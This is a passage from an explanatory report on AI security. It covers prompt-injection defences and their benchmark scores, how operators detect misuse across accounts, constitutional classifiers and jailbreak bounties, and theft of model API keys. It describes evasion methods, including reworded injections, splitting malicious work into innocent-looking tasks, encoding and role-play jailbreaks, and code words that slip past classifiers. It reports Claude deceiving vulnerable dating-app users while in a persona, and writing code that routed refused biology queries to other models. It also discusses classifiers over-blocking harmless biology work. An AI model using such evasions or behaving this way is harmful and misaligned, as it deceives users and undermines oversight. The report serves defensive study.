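Other researchers have broken defences by adapting to them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two studies from 2025. In one, adaptive attacks got past all eight published injection defences more than half the time. In the other, they beat twelve published defences more than 90% of the time.

An attacker may not need an automated search. *CoDeL* (2026) took 48 attacks from AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents, and reworded them by hand. The attacker's goal, the position of the text and the target tool stayed the same, but the instruction now read like part of the normal work instead of openly overriding the user's request. Three defences had limited the original attacks to success rates of 6% to 15%. The reworded attacks succeeded more often, which suggests that the defences had partly been detecting a style of writing.

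Reminders similar to Gemini's warning have also failed elsewhere. *MINE* (2026) tested defences on an older open model, Llama 3.1, using attack texts that matched the topic of the surrounding document. Two defences based on added instructions let through 61% and 80% of attacks in shorter documents, and more than 97% in longer ones. Two others blocked attacks only by making the model ignore the whole document, so it answered fewer than 10% of questions about the shorter documents correctly. A low attack success rate means little unless the tester also reports how well the assistant still does its job. With the filter that *MINE* proposes, 5% of attacks succeeded and 85% of answers were correct, but 23% of attacks in longer documents succeeded.

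The defence tested in *SIEVE* (2025) seems to have held up well. When an attacking model was given the defence's rules and rewrote each injection to get around them, the attack success rate rose only from 5.9% to 7.5%. But the model rewrote each injection only once. A longer search might have succeeded more often, since the TAP attack used more than 2,000 queries to find its best text against Gemini 2.5.

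### What newer models score

The Gemini results are for models from early 2025, and the best models now resist much better. A common benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan measures the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts. Against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, that chance was 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in 100 attempts about 99% of the time. The measured figure is lower, which suggests that the model resisted repeated attempts in some situations and failed quickly in others.

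By July 2026, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, according to figures quoted by the security expert Schneier (2026) in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The success rate was 16.5% against Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, and 20.0% against the strongest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported a score of 1.0% for that model and 9.2% for the best competitor, Gemini 3.7 Flash. Most other companies' models scored between 24% and 53%. In the same document, Opus 5 scored 4.8%, more than double its July score, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reported. A score on a fixed benchmark depends heavily on which attacks the benchmark includes.

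Anthropic warns that fixed benchmarks can give a false sense of security, and it also published results for stronger attackers. In the coding and computer-use tests, an automated attacker from Gray Swan practised on the scenarios before making 200 attempts in each. Many of Anthropic's products also run probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts without probes | Successful attempts with probes |
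|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer by mouse and keyboard | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browsing, attacks developed on an older model | 2.64% | 0%, with a further check on the agent's actions |

Against the stronger attacker, the probes cut the share of successful attempts by more than three quarters. But the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 coding scenarios, compared with 38 without the probes. Anthropic considers this test very generous to the attacker, since real attackers don't know the exact set-up they are targeting and risk being caught with every attempt. That is fair, although attackers can practise on their own account first, as the researchers behind EchoLeak did.

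The stronger attacker succeeded only when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in place of Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 has a classifier that looks for attempts to misuse it for hacking and passes suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, as happened with about 64% of the requests in the test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to a successful attack. The safeguard against malicious users had therefore weakened the defence against hidden instructions, and Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. Opus 4.8 may also have looked especially weak because Gray Swan trained at least the earlier version of its attacker on earlier Claude models.

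More capable models are still not always more resistant. When both models reasoned before answering, the same stronger attacker succeeded in 91% of its attempts against Opus 5 but only 19% against the less capable Claude Sonnet 5. With probes on, the rates were 18% for Opus 5 and 16% for Sonnet 5.

Progress has been clearest for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that an attacker with 200 attempts could break Claude Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of scenarios involving this kind of agent, or 57.1% with safeguards. These percentages correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. Anthropic's September test also had 14 scenarios, and attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in two. If the scenarios and attackers were similar, this is a big improvement in seven months. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release of Fable 5.1's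 successor in November.

### Safeguards that do not rely on the model's judgement

An operator can also assume that some injections will succeed and limit what they can do. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (June 2025) described five measures that Google was adding to supplement Gemini's training. Two still depended on a model's judgement: classifiers that screen emails and files for malicious instructions, and reminders to Gemini to stick to the user's task. A third told users when Google had stopped an attack.

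The remaining two limited what Gemini's output could do. Ordinary software blocked images from outside addresses, and Google said this meant EchoLeak's method of stealing data did not apply to Gemini. The software also removed links to sites on Google's list of unsafe sites. Filters like these work no matter how cleverly an attacker words the email, but they block only the routes their designers thought of. The calendar attack on Gemini needs no image or link, because the stolen number leaves through the calendar itself.

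Asking the user to confirm an action covers more routes. In Google's example, Gemini responds to a request to delete all of Saturday's events by listing them and waiting for approval. A similar check before editing a shared event could stop the calendar attack if the message showed the passport number and who would be able to see it. But too many confirmation requests would annoy users, and those who approve dozens a day are likely to stop reading them.

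Limited permissions avoid this problem. An assistant that only has to summarise an invitation doesn't need to be able to edit it, and without that ability the calendar attack has no tool to call. Stopping an agent from sending data out, the obvious answer to Willison's "lethal trifecta", is the same kind of limit. But people want assistants that can summarise an invitation, check their diary and reply in one go.

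Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a more thorough design, called CaMeL, in 2025. Shi and colleagues describe it as treating the model as untrusted and relying on the surrounding system for security. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the emails or web pages but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every action against fixed rules.

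If a user asks such a system to summarise an invitation, the plan is to fetch the event, summarise it and show the result. Hidden instructions in the event cannot add a step that edits the calendar, because the model that writes the plan never reads them. They can still corrupt the summary, so a phishing email like the ones Barracuda found could get an assistant to describe it as urgent, but not to pay anyone.

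This protection makes an assistant less flexible. An assistant often has to read something before it can determine what to do next, for example when a user asks it to deal with whatever is in the inbox. A plan made in advance can't cover every possibility, so the system has to either ask the user or let the untrusted text influence its actions. Someone also has to write the rules, and strict ones will block some legitimate work. Shi and colleagues recommend combining designs like CaMeL with a well-trained model, because neither removes the need for the other.

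### Can anyone solve prompt injection?

OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has taken a similar view. Schneier goes further, calling prevention impossible in general, while acknowledging that developers are getting much better at blocking particular attacks. The main argument for this view is that developers can train a model only on attacks they have found or can generate, while attackers can look for others. As long as instructions and data share one sequence of tokens, nobody can check every possible wording.

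One of Schneier's readers objected that the research behind the claim of impossibility concerned jailbreaks, not hidden instructions. The reader accepted that it might always be possible to confuse current models to some extent, but thought that a different architecture could keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The objection to "impossible" is reasonable, but it offers little help to operators, who have to defend the models they have.

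The Decoder ran a more optimistic headline because no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. But a perfect score against a limited set of attacks is the kind of evidence that misled Google DeepMind's team before it tried adaptive ones. Willison (2026) made a similar point in June about a system that had withstood 6,000 attempts. If those attempts were typical of future attacks, the true success rate would probably be below 0.05%, but a more skilled attacker could succeed more often.

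The case for security by design holds however this dispute is settled, because a system can be safe against a particular theft even if its model is easy to fool, as long as the model has no way to carry it out. For serious harms this is the stronger approach at present, since a determined attacker still got through in 36 of 40 coding scenarios with Anthropic's probes running. Where a mistake is easy to undo, a well-trained model with good filters may be enough, and a design like CaMeL may not be worth the lost flexibility.

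Willison similarly accepts that training has made attacks much harder, but still advises against deploying a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage. An operator can follow this advice and still use agents, for instance by having the assistant prepare a payment and the user send it. The user then has to check the details each time, which uses up some of the time the assistant saves.

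## How do operators detect misuse that looks harmless in a single conversation?

An attacker who can open an account can ask the model for help directly, without tricking anyone else's assistant. The operator can catch a plainly forbidden request by checking just that request and the model's answer. But many requests that help with a fraud or a break-in would be fine coming from someone else. To catch these, the operator has to look at what an account, or a network of accounts, does over days or weeks.

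### Dating apps run on Claude

In April 2026, Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to run a network of more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented people on the apps and at least 25,000 real people who had talked to them. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for the invented people in that time, or roughly two every second.

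The feed of profiles had about three AI personas for each real person. The studio paid the real people per message, video call and social media follow. To reassure suspicious users, they did what Claude could not, such as appearing live on video. Their messages also came partly from AI, because a smaller model from another company suggested three replies and the worker tapped one. Users had a limited allowance of messages and matches and bought coins to get more. Anthropic doesn't say how much they spent.

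Very little of this was visible in any one conversation. The studio's system prompt resembled that of an ordinary role-play or companion app. It instructed Claude never to reveal that the persona was automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. Someone who knowingly signed up for an AI companion might want it to behave that way. This was fraud because the users were paying and didn't know the persona was automated, and neither fact appeared in the text of the conversation.

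In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, the model's written reasoning identified the harm, including some in which the user had mentioned a serious illness or acute distress. The model still answered in character, as it did in effectively all the sampled exchanges. This was probably because the system prompt had set up the whole conversation as role play, and a concern partway through did not outweigh that setup. Such reasoning might be more useful as evidence about the customer. If the operator collected a handful of similar remarks across thousands of personas, they would point to a single studio.

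Anthropic stopped the operation by banning the studio's accounts, including many throwaway organisations and accounts held by its employees. Most of the accounts belonged to Chinese proxy reseller networks, and Anthropic says its general checks for account abuse often catch these. Checks on how customers sign up, pay and connect can detect misuse even when every message looks innocent.

No other company could see the whole scheme either. The apps contained a component that switched on only while Apple or Google was reviewing them, and the studio used other companies' models for profile pictures and the workers' replies. Anthropic passed its findings to the app stores and the other AI companies.

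Reuters' *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reported that OpenAI had found a similar fraud, in which a cluster of ChatGPT accounts ran a dating scam on Indonesian men and, by OpenAI's estimate, probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating service, then pressed the men to complete tasks that required large payments. A request for help with an advertisement gives a classifier very little evidence of fraud.

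### Checking one exchange

The first safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which works best when attackers are open about their intent. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer. The developer got further by dividing the work into web-development tasks that each looked ordinary. In another case, Claude refused to write a report for a user linked to Chinese security services, but after further prompting it wrote guidance on controlling ten named citizens.

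Operators therefore add classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described how Anthropic trains its own. The developers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is and isn't allowed. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, but helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not. A language model without safety training then writes many examples of allowed and disallowed requests and answers. The developers add translations, paraphrases and versions disguised in the style of known jailbreaks, and train the classifiers on all of these examples. If a new danger appears, they can edit the list and generate new examples.

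The original system had two classifiers. One read the user's request. The other scored the answer after every token as the model wrote it, and cut the answer off if the score passed a threshold.

The team focused on universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a subject. A person who needs a model's help to make a chemical weapon would have many questions and could not tell right answers from wrong ones, so getting past the safeguards only occasionally would not help much.

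In the first test, Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months, and none got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The team traced one apparent success to a programming error that had let participants see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

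The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic revised it and tested the new version on 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks. The revised classifiers reduced the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They required 23.7% more computation and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations Anthropic sampled, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

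### A week of public attacks

In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and challenged the public to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nearly 14,000 people tried. The 339 who passed at least one question held more than 300,000 chats over about 3,700 hours. Four participants passed all eight, all in the last two days, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. The most successful approaches included encoding text, setting up role play and replacing dangerous words with innocent ones.

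Anthropic argues that real attackers would have a harder time than the demo's participants. The demo immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try following the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could look for accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifiers, investigate them and fix any weaknesses their users had found.

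Operators have a strong reason to keep track of accounts. Someone searching for a jailbreak usually fails many times first, and those failures are easy to spot if the operator connects them. A detector that Eykholt and colleagues tested on an image classifier relied on the same pattern.

### A cheaper system

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that further testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter pieces of a forbidden request through a long, harmless text, or have the model answer in code words. A classifier given only the answer might have no way to detect what "food flavorings" stood for. Such disguises also made the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of advanced science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 49% under one disguise and to 32% under another.

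The team replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. This made it harder for attackers to find disguises that worked, but raised the cost of running classifiers by half. To save money, the team then put a much cheaper check, called a probe, in front of the new classifier. The probe applies a simple formula to numbers the model already computes internally as it writes.

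When the probe gives an exchange a high score, the full classifier checks it, and a weighted combination of the two scores decides whether to refuse it. The probe can therefore raise many false alarms without users noticing. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system silently on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of all exchanges to the full classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% more computation.

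Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. Most of that drop came earlier, since the team's baseline version already refused only 0.073% of traffic.

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Red-teaming queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
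| Two stages, without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. At the rate for the first system in the table, they would have found about four, so the new version is probably stronger, though some of the difference could be luck. The results also depend on who is attacking. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system that had no probe, but Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

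OpenAI uses a similar system. A fast filter first checks whether an exchange concerns a dangerous subject such as biology, and only exchanges that do go on to a check that uses more compute. Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts instead.

### Harmless requests that set off the classifiers

The 0.05% figure applies to classifiers for a narrow set of weapons topics. In June 2026, Anthropic released a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, with classifiers that covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model. Flagged requests went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, as they did on Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1. Anthropic said at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions involved such a switch.

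Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company chose to have its classifiers block a band of requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin". A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers then reaches only material in this band. When researchers at Amazon reported a way round the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged routine coding and debugging more often.

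Biology users were affected most. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch so that people in other fields could start using the model. A small outside test published under the name seconds0 found that Fable 5 blocked 43 of 120 multiple-choice exam questions, while Opus 4.8 answered all of them. Fable 5 blocked all 15 high-school biology questions but only 11 of the 15 on virology, the more dangerous subject.

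In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. This cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 still sent professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model.

Anthropic has acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, it charges for blocked requests in some categories, including biology, so users may have to pay when the classifiers are wrong. Anthropic says these categories have the fewest false positives. AI safeguards can also block defenders, as they did when Hugging Face made forensic requests after the July 2026 intrusion.

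Even very strict classifiers of this kind would probably have let the dating apps through. Anthropic lists fraud and scams as outside the scope of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, although it has separate classifiers for some other kinds of misuse. A fraud classifier would still have had to tell the studio's personas from those of an honest companion app. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about advanced biology, where the same experiment can serve a treatment or a weapon and the user's intent is often unclear from the text.

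### The espionage campaign of 2025

A hacking campaign that Anthropic discovered in mid-September 2025 deliberately exploited this limit. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

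The attackers built software that divided each break-in into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences, which is a real profession that involves the same tasks. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

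Anthropic says the group's sustained activity eventually triggered detection. The group did not use Claude as a person asking for advice would. At its peak, it sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second. It also fed in far more data than it got back as text, which suggested that Claude was sorting stolen files rather than writing explanations. An operator can measure the request rate and the ratio of input to output without deciding whether any single request is malicious.

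The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, told affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data. Afterwards, the company improved its classifiers for hacking and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early. This early-detection work was probably a response to the role play, which had kept the group undetected for long enough to launch its campaign.

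The published account does not include information on how well the new systems work. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anthropic disrupted the operations it described, but several had already caused serious damage. One group had extracted data from about 200 customers of a single software company.

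### From one flag to a network

Checks on single exchanges and checks on whole accounts work best together, because investigators can use a flagged exchange to decide where to look. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed genetic changes to the chikungunya virus. The changes could make the virus spread more easily and escape immunity. Investigators looked further after the block because the project seemed civilian but was to take place at a military research institute.

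They found that the request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform routed its traffic through the United States to hide its origin. Its developers also bought access from resellers and used accounts under fake identities.

Investigators can link accounts by their network connections or their users' behaviour. Anthropic connected one reseller to a banned group of accounts because both used the same proxies, and it traced other accounts through a shared exit point on a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's location. *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report on a network whose users posed as lovers, investment experts and police officers. Their stories differed, but they followed the same pattern of deception, with fake profiles and forged documents.

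None of these clues proves much alone, since plenty of honest people use a VPN or several accounts. Anthropic found nine accounts belonging to a group of Russian freelancers who were building software for attack drones, and eight of them had been used only for ordinary freelance work. Human investigators can weigh several weak clues together, but they are slower and more expensive than a classifier, and they can make mistakes. Anthropic publishes error rates for its classifiers, but its case studies include none for bans.

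Statistics on banned accounts also reflect what an operator is good at finding. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts banned for malicious hacking in a year. About two thirds had used AI to make attack tools such as malware. Making such tools may well be the most common kind of malicious hacking on Claude, but it is also easier to recognise in one exchange than a network scan or a password test.

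### What a ban achieves

The chikungunya platform was back within days of the ban, even though Anthropic had also worked with partners to take down the networks relaying its traffic. Within weeks, its developers were using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. They also changed the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models, and they wrote a test that failed if one of these questions reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for the change, which the developers had described as a fix for excessive refusals.

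Banning an account also cannot undo what the user has already made. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic closed the account, but the platform ran on local machines with a local model and no longer depended on Claude.

Bans can still cost attackers money because they have to buy new accounts, and each new set gives the operator another chance to recognise the same habits. Anthropic says it records these habits, which it calls digital signatures, to catch people when they return. This probably works better against a business like the dating studio, which needs thousands of uninterrupted conversations, than against someone who needs a few answers. A reseller also spreads the cost of lost accounts over many customers, as the campaigns to copy Claude have done on a much larger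 scale.

Checks on individual exchanges can limit the damage while an account goes undetected. One researcher, in a region Anthropic does not serve, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. The account checks failed during those weeks, but classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used two of its weakest models. These helped mainly with data analysis, study design and editing, and Anthropic judges that they helped much less than its best models could have.

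### The cost to privacy

A classifier can judge an exchange without the operator storing it afterwards, but finding a pattern across weeks usually requires the operator to keep the conversations, or at least a detailed record of them. Many businesses had zero data retention agreements with Anthropic, under which it would not store their data. These agreements also protected people who wanted to hide what they were doing. The chikungunya platform, for example, used a zero data retention service to conceal its content.

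When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required 30 days of retention for all traffic to that model and others as capable. Anthropic said it needed the data to find new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and to reduce false positives. It promised to log every time an employee looked at the data, to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train models on it. Anthropic said the rule affected only customers with zero data retention, because it already stored other customers' data.

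Anthropic's data retention requirement kept some of the most cautious customers from using its models. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing the data would break privacy rules. Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them. Anthropic dropped the requirement less than three months after introducing it.

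Anthropic and OpenAI have both proposed moving the monitoring to the customer instead. The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data* described a plan in which conversations stay on the customer's own infrastructure and Anthropic's automated systems check them there. The Stack expected the 30-day period to remain. This plan should suit a hospital that worries about confidentiality, but a customer who is an attacker would control the machines that hold the evidence. It could also be harder to notice that accounts at different companies belong to the same group, unless the automated systems report enough back to the operator.

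Reviewing conversations can affect the privacy of the customer's users as well as the customer. To understand the dating apps, Anthropic sampled conversations in which people had written about illness and distress. These people thought they were confiding in someone they had met on a dating app, and had no reason to expect that an AI company might read what they wrote. But it would have been much harder for Anthropic to establish that anyone was being deceived without reading some of those conversations.

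## What happens when attackers steal access to a model?

After an operator bans an attacker, the attacker can come back with a stolen API key. The requests then appear to come from the customer who owns the key, and that customer gets the bill. Some thieves use the model themselves, while others sell access through proxy resellers, whose customers include companies that copy models by distillation. The cloud security company Sysdig named this crime "LLMjacking" in May 2024, after the large language models (LLMs) that thieves were using.

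### Where keys leak

Developers often leave keys in public code or inside apps that anyone can download. Criminals search for these keys on a large scale. In September 2026, Anthropic described a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. This person downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, took them apart and searched for keys and passwords with TruffleHog, a tool that companies also use to find their own leaks. Truffle Security, which makes the tool, found 2,863 working Google keys exposed online, according to The Daily Perspective's *Google's $82,000 Wake-Up Call* (2026).

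Other thieves take keys from developers' computers. Unit 42, the incident response team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes malicious code packages that steal keys from developers who install them and then infect the software those developers release. Anthropic found a group that advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and stole the customers' Claude logins to sell to other resellers.

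AI agents can also leak keys. In March 2026, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was running agents on a personal server. AI had written much of the app that controlled them, and a bug in the app silently switched off the login page. METR (2026) reports that an attacker found the site and asked an agent for its API key. METR suspects the attacker had been searching newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents.

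### From a stolen key to a resale business

*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) was Sysdig's first account of attackers stealing access to AI models. The attackers broke into a system through a known flaw in its web software and stole the credentials for its owner's cloud account. Their script could test credentials against ten AI services without using a model for any real work. It sent an invalid request, and the error message showed whether the credentials gave access.

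The attackers also checked whether the owner was recording prompts. On Amazon's AI service Bedrock, the standard log shows that someone used a model but not what they asked. Customers have to switch on a separate log for that. The attackers appeared to be using a program called OAI Reverse Proxy, whose developers say it will not use an Amazon key if prompt logging is on. A reverse proxy takes requests from many people and passes them on, in this case using a pool of keys, so the thief can sell access repeatedly without revealing the keys to buyers.

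Brucato estimated that the theft could cost a victim over $46,000 a day. This worst case assumes that the attacker uses one model up to Amazon's limit of 500,000 tokens a minute in each of four regions, at an average price of $0.016 per thousand tokens.

Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) examined how thieves used their access. Sysdig recorded more than 85,000 requests over several months, including 61,000 within three hours on one day in July. About 95% of the prompts it analysed were role play, much of it sexual. One user appeared to be a student getting help with a university project from Russia, where Amazon had restricted its services. These figures cover only thieves who had not checked whether prompts were being logged, so they may leave out the more careful ones. Some attackers had also become bolder, switching on models the owner had never enabled or deleting the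 settings that recorded prompts.

By 2026, resellers were operating openly. Unit 42 describes services known as "transfer stations", many of which advertise on Chinese marketplaces such as Taobao. Most of their customers seem to be developers looking for lower prices. According to Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026), stolen access can sell for 70% to 90% below the normal price. Unit 42 has seen thieves add an exposed key to a transfer station within minutes, which leaves the owner little time to notice the leak.

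### Microsoft against Storm-2139

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service sells access to OpenAI's models. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using keys belonging to the service's customers to make images that Microsoft's rules prohibited. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the thieves took keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. It was not known how they had obtained all of the keys, although Microsoft says elsewhere that they collected exposed credentials from public sources.

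Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. Its members wrote and supplied two programs. One gave users a simple page for requesting images from OpenAI's image model DALL-E. The other was a reverse proxy that sent the requests to Microsoft with stolen keys. It had the same name as the proxy Brucato had found. The software also tried to stop Microsoft's system from rewriting prompts to make them safer, and told users when the content filter had rejected a request. According to Microsoft, this feedback helped the group work out how to get past the filter. Users made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

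The complaint describes Microsoft's general process for detecting abuse. Classifiers label prompts and outputs, other software tracks how often and how seriously a customer breaks the rules, and employees can review what these systems flag. Microsoft then usually emails the customer to ask for an explanation. This process is designed for customers who misuse the service themselves, but the email could also be how an honest customer first learns that someone has stolen a key.

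After the discovery, Microsoft revoked the group's access and strengthened its safeguards, teiss reported. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction that allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that after the court made the filings public in January, members speculated about who the defendants were, in online channels that Microsoft was monitoring. Some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and suspected members emailed the lawyers to blame one another. One email mentioned a proxy with more than 3,500 users.

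In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It said it was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement in the US and abroad.

Microsoft presents the members' reaction as evidence that the lawsuit was a strong deterrent. The reaction shows that some of them were worried, but Microsoft gives no figures for how much stolen access the group used before and after the seizure. The court's early orders did not decide whether the allegations were true. The lawsuit seems to have been most useful for identifying people, since Microsoft says the first filing helped it learn more about the group. The lawsuit came too late to protect the owners of the keys, because Microsoft filed it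 about five months after discovering the thefts.

### The bills in 2026

The largest sums in Sysdig's early reports were estimates, but victims have since received bills of that size. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on cases handled by Mandiant, its incident response business. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that fraudulent charges in some of these cases exceeded $100,000 in a single day. The victims included banks and other financial firms, retailers, and technology and transport companies. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) puts the upper end of the losses at $1m.

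A much smaller loss can still threaten a small company. In February 2026, a three-developer team in Mexico that normally spent about $180 a month on AI services received a bill of $82,314 for roughly two days of use.

These cases are known because they were unusually expensive, so they don't show what a typical loss is. Adding up the losses would also be misleading, because reports often repeat the same cases. For example, Okta, which sells login software, lists three recent losses, of nearly $1 million, $25,000 and $600,000. The $600,000 loss is evidently METR's, and the loss of nearly $1 million may well be from a case that Unit 42 handled.

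### Three weeks on someone else's key

A stolen key can also help an attacker harm other organisations. During several break-ins, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole their targets' AI keys, which were held by the targets' software suppliers. They used one of these keys for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain, probed an online identity platform and continued an attack on a non-profit. One affiliate also used the key to work on a website for selling stolen payment card details.

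Anthropic says criminals can sell a stolen key, use it for free computing power, and use it as cover, because their activity appears to be the owner's. This cover weakens the account checks that operators use to find misuse. A new account that starts scanning networks at high speed looks suspicious, but the same scanning may not stand out on the account of a software company that has sent thousands of technical requests a day for months. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen keys, rotating between them to blend in with the owners' traffic.

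The owner and the operator each see part of what is happening. The owner knows which requests its own staff and software made, so any others on the bill must have come from someone else. The operator can see where requests come from and may be able to read them. It can also compare customers, and would have good reason to be suspicious if one internet address suddenly used the keys of five unrelated companies. But it cannot easily tell a thief from a new employee or a contractor.

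Anthropic does not explain what ended the three weeks. The theft from METR also lasted three weeks, and METR has explained why it did not notice sooner. Its staff regularly run large tests on unreleased models, so they were used to heavy usage and strange error messages. Its usage dashboard did not show everyone the requests rejected for exceeding the rate limit. The AI developer had also given METR its credits for free, so there was no growing bill to attract attention. By the time METR realised that the extra usage was not part of an evaluation, the attacker had spent credits worth about $600,000.

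### What would have stopped the thieves sooner?

A spending cap is the most direct protection against a huge bill. If the thieves in the Mexican case spent at a steady rate, a $1,000 cap would have stopped them in about 35 minutes and still allowed more than five times the team's usual monthly spending. METR could not have set a cap because its type of key did not allow one at the time. Caps also fail when a thief has taken over an administrator's account. Unit 42 reports that criminals use such accounts to remove billing limits and turn off alerts. A cap also might not have stopped misuse of the ShinyHunters key if the attacks cost only a small part of what its owner normally spent.

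Alerts on unusual use can catch misuse that costs less, but they have to be set up so that people notice them. METR has added spending alerts where it can and monitoring for unusual use of keys, and has worked to remove meaningless alerts. In Sysdig's first case, the thieves' tests produced an unusual error in the owner's cloud log, and Brucato published a detection rule for it. An owner who acted on that alert could cancel the credentials before the thieves sold any access. Thieves can change how they test keys, though, so this rule may no longer catch many of them.

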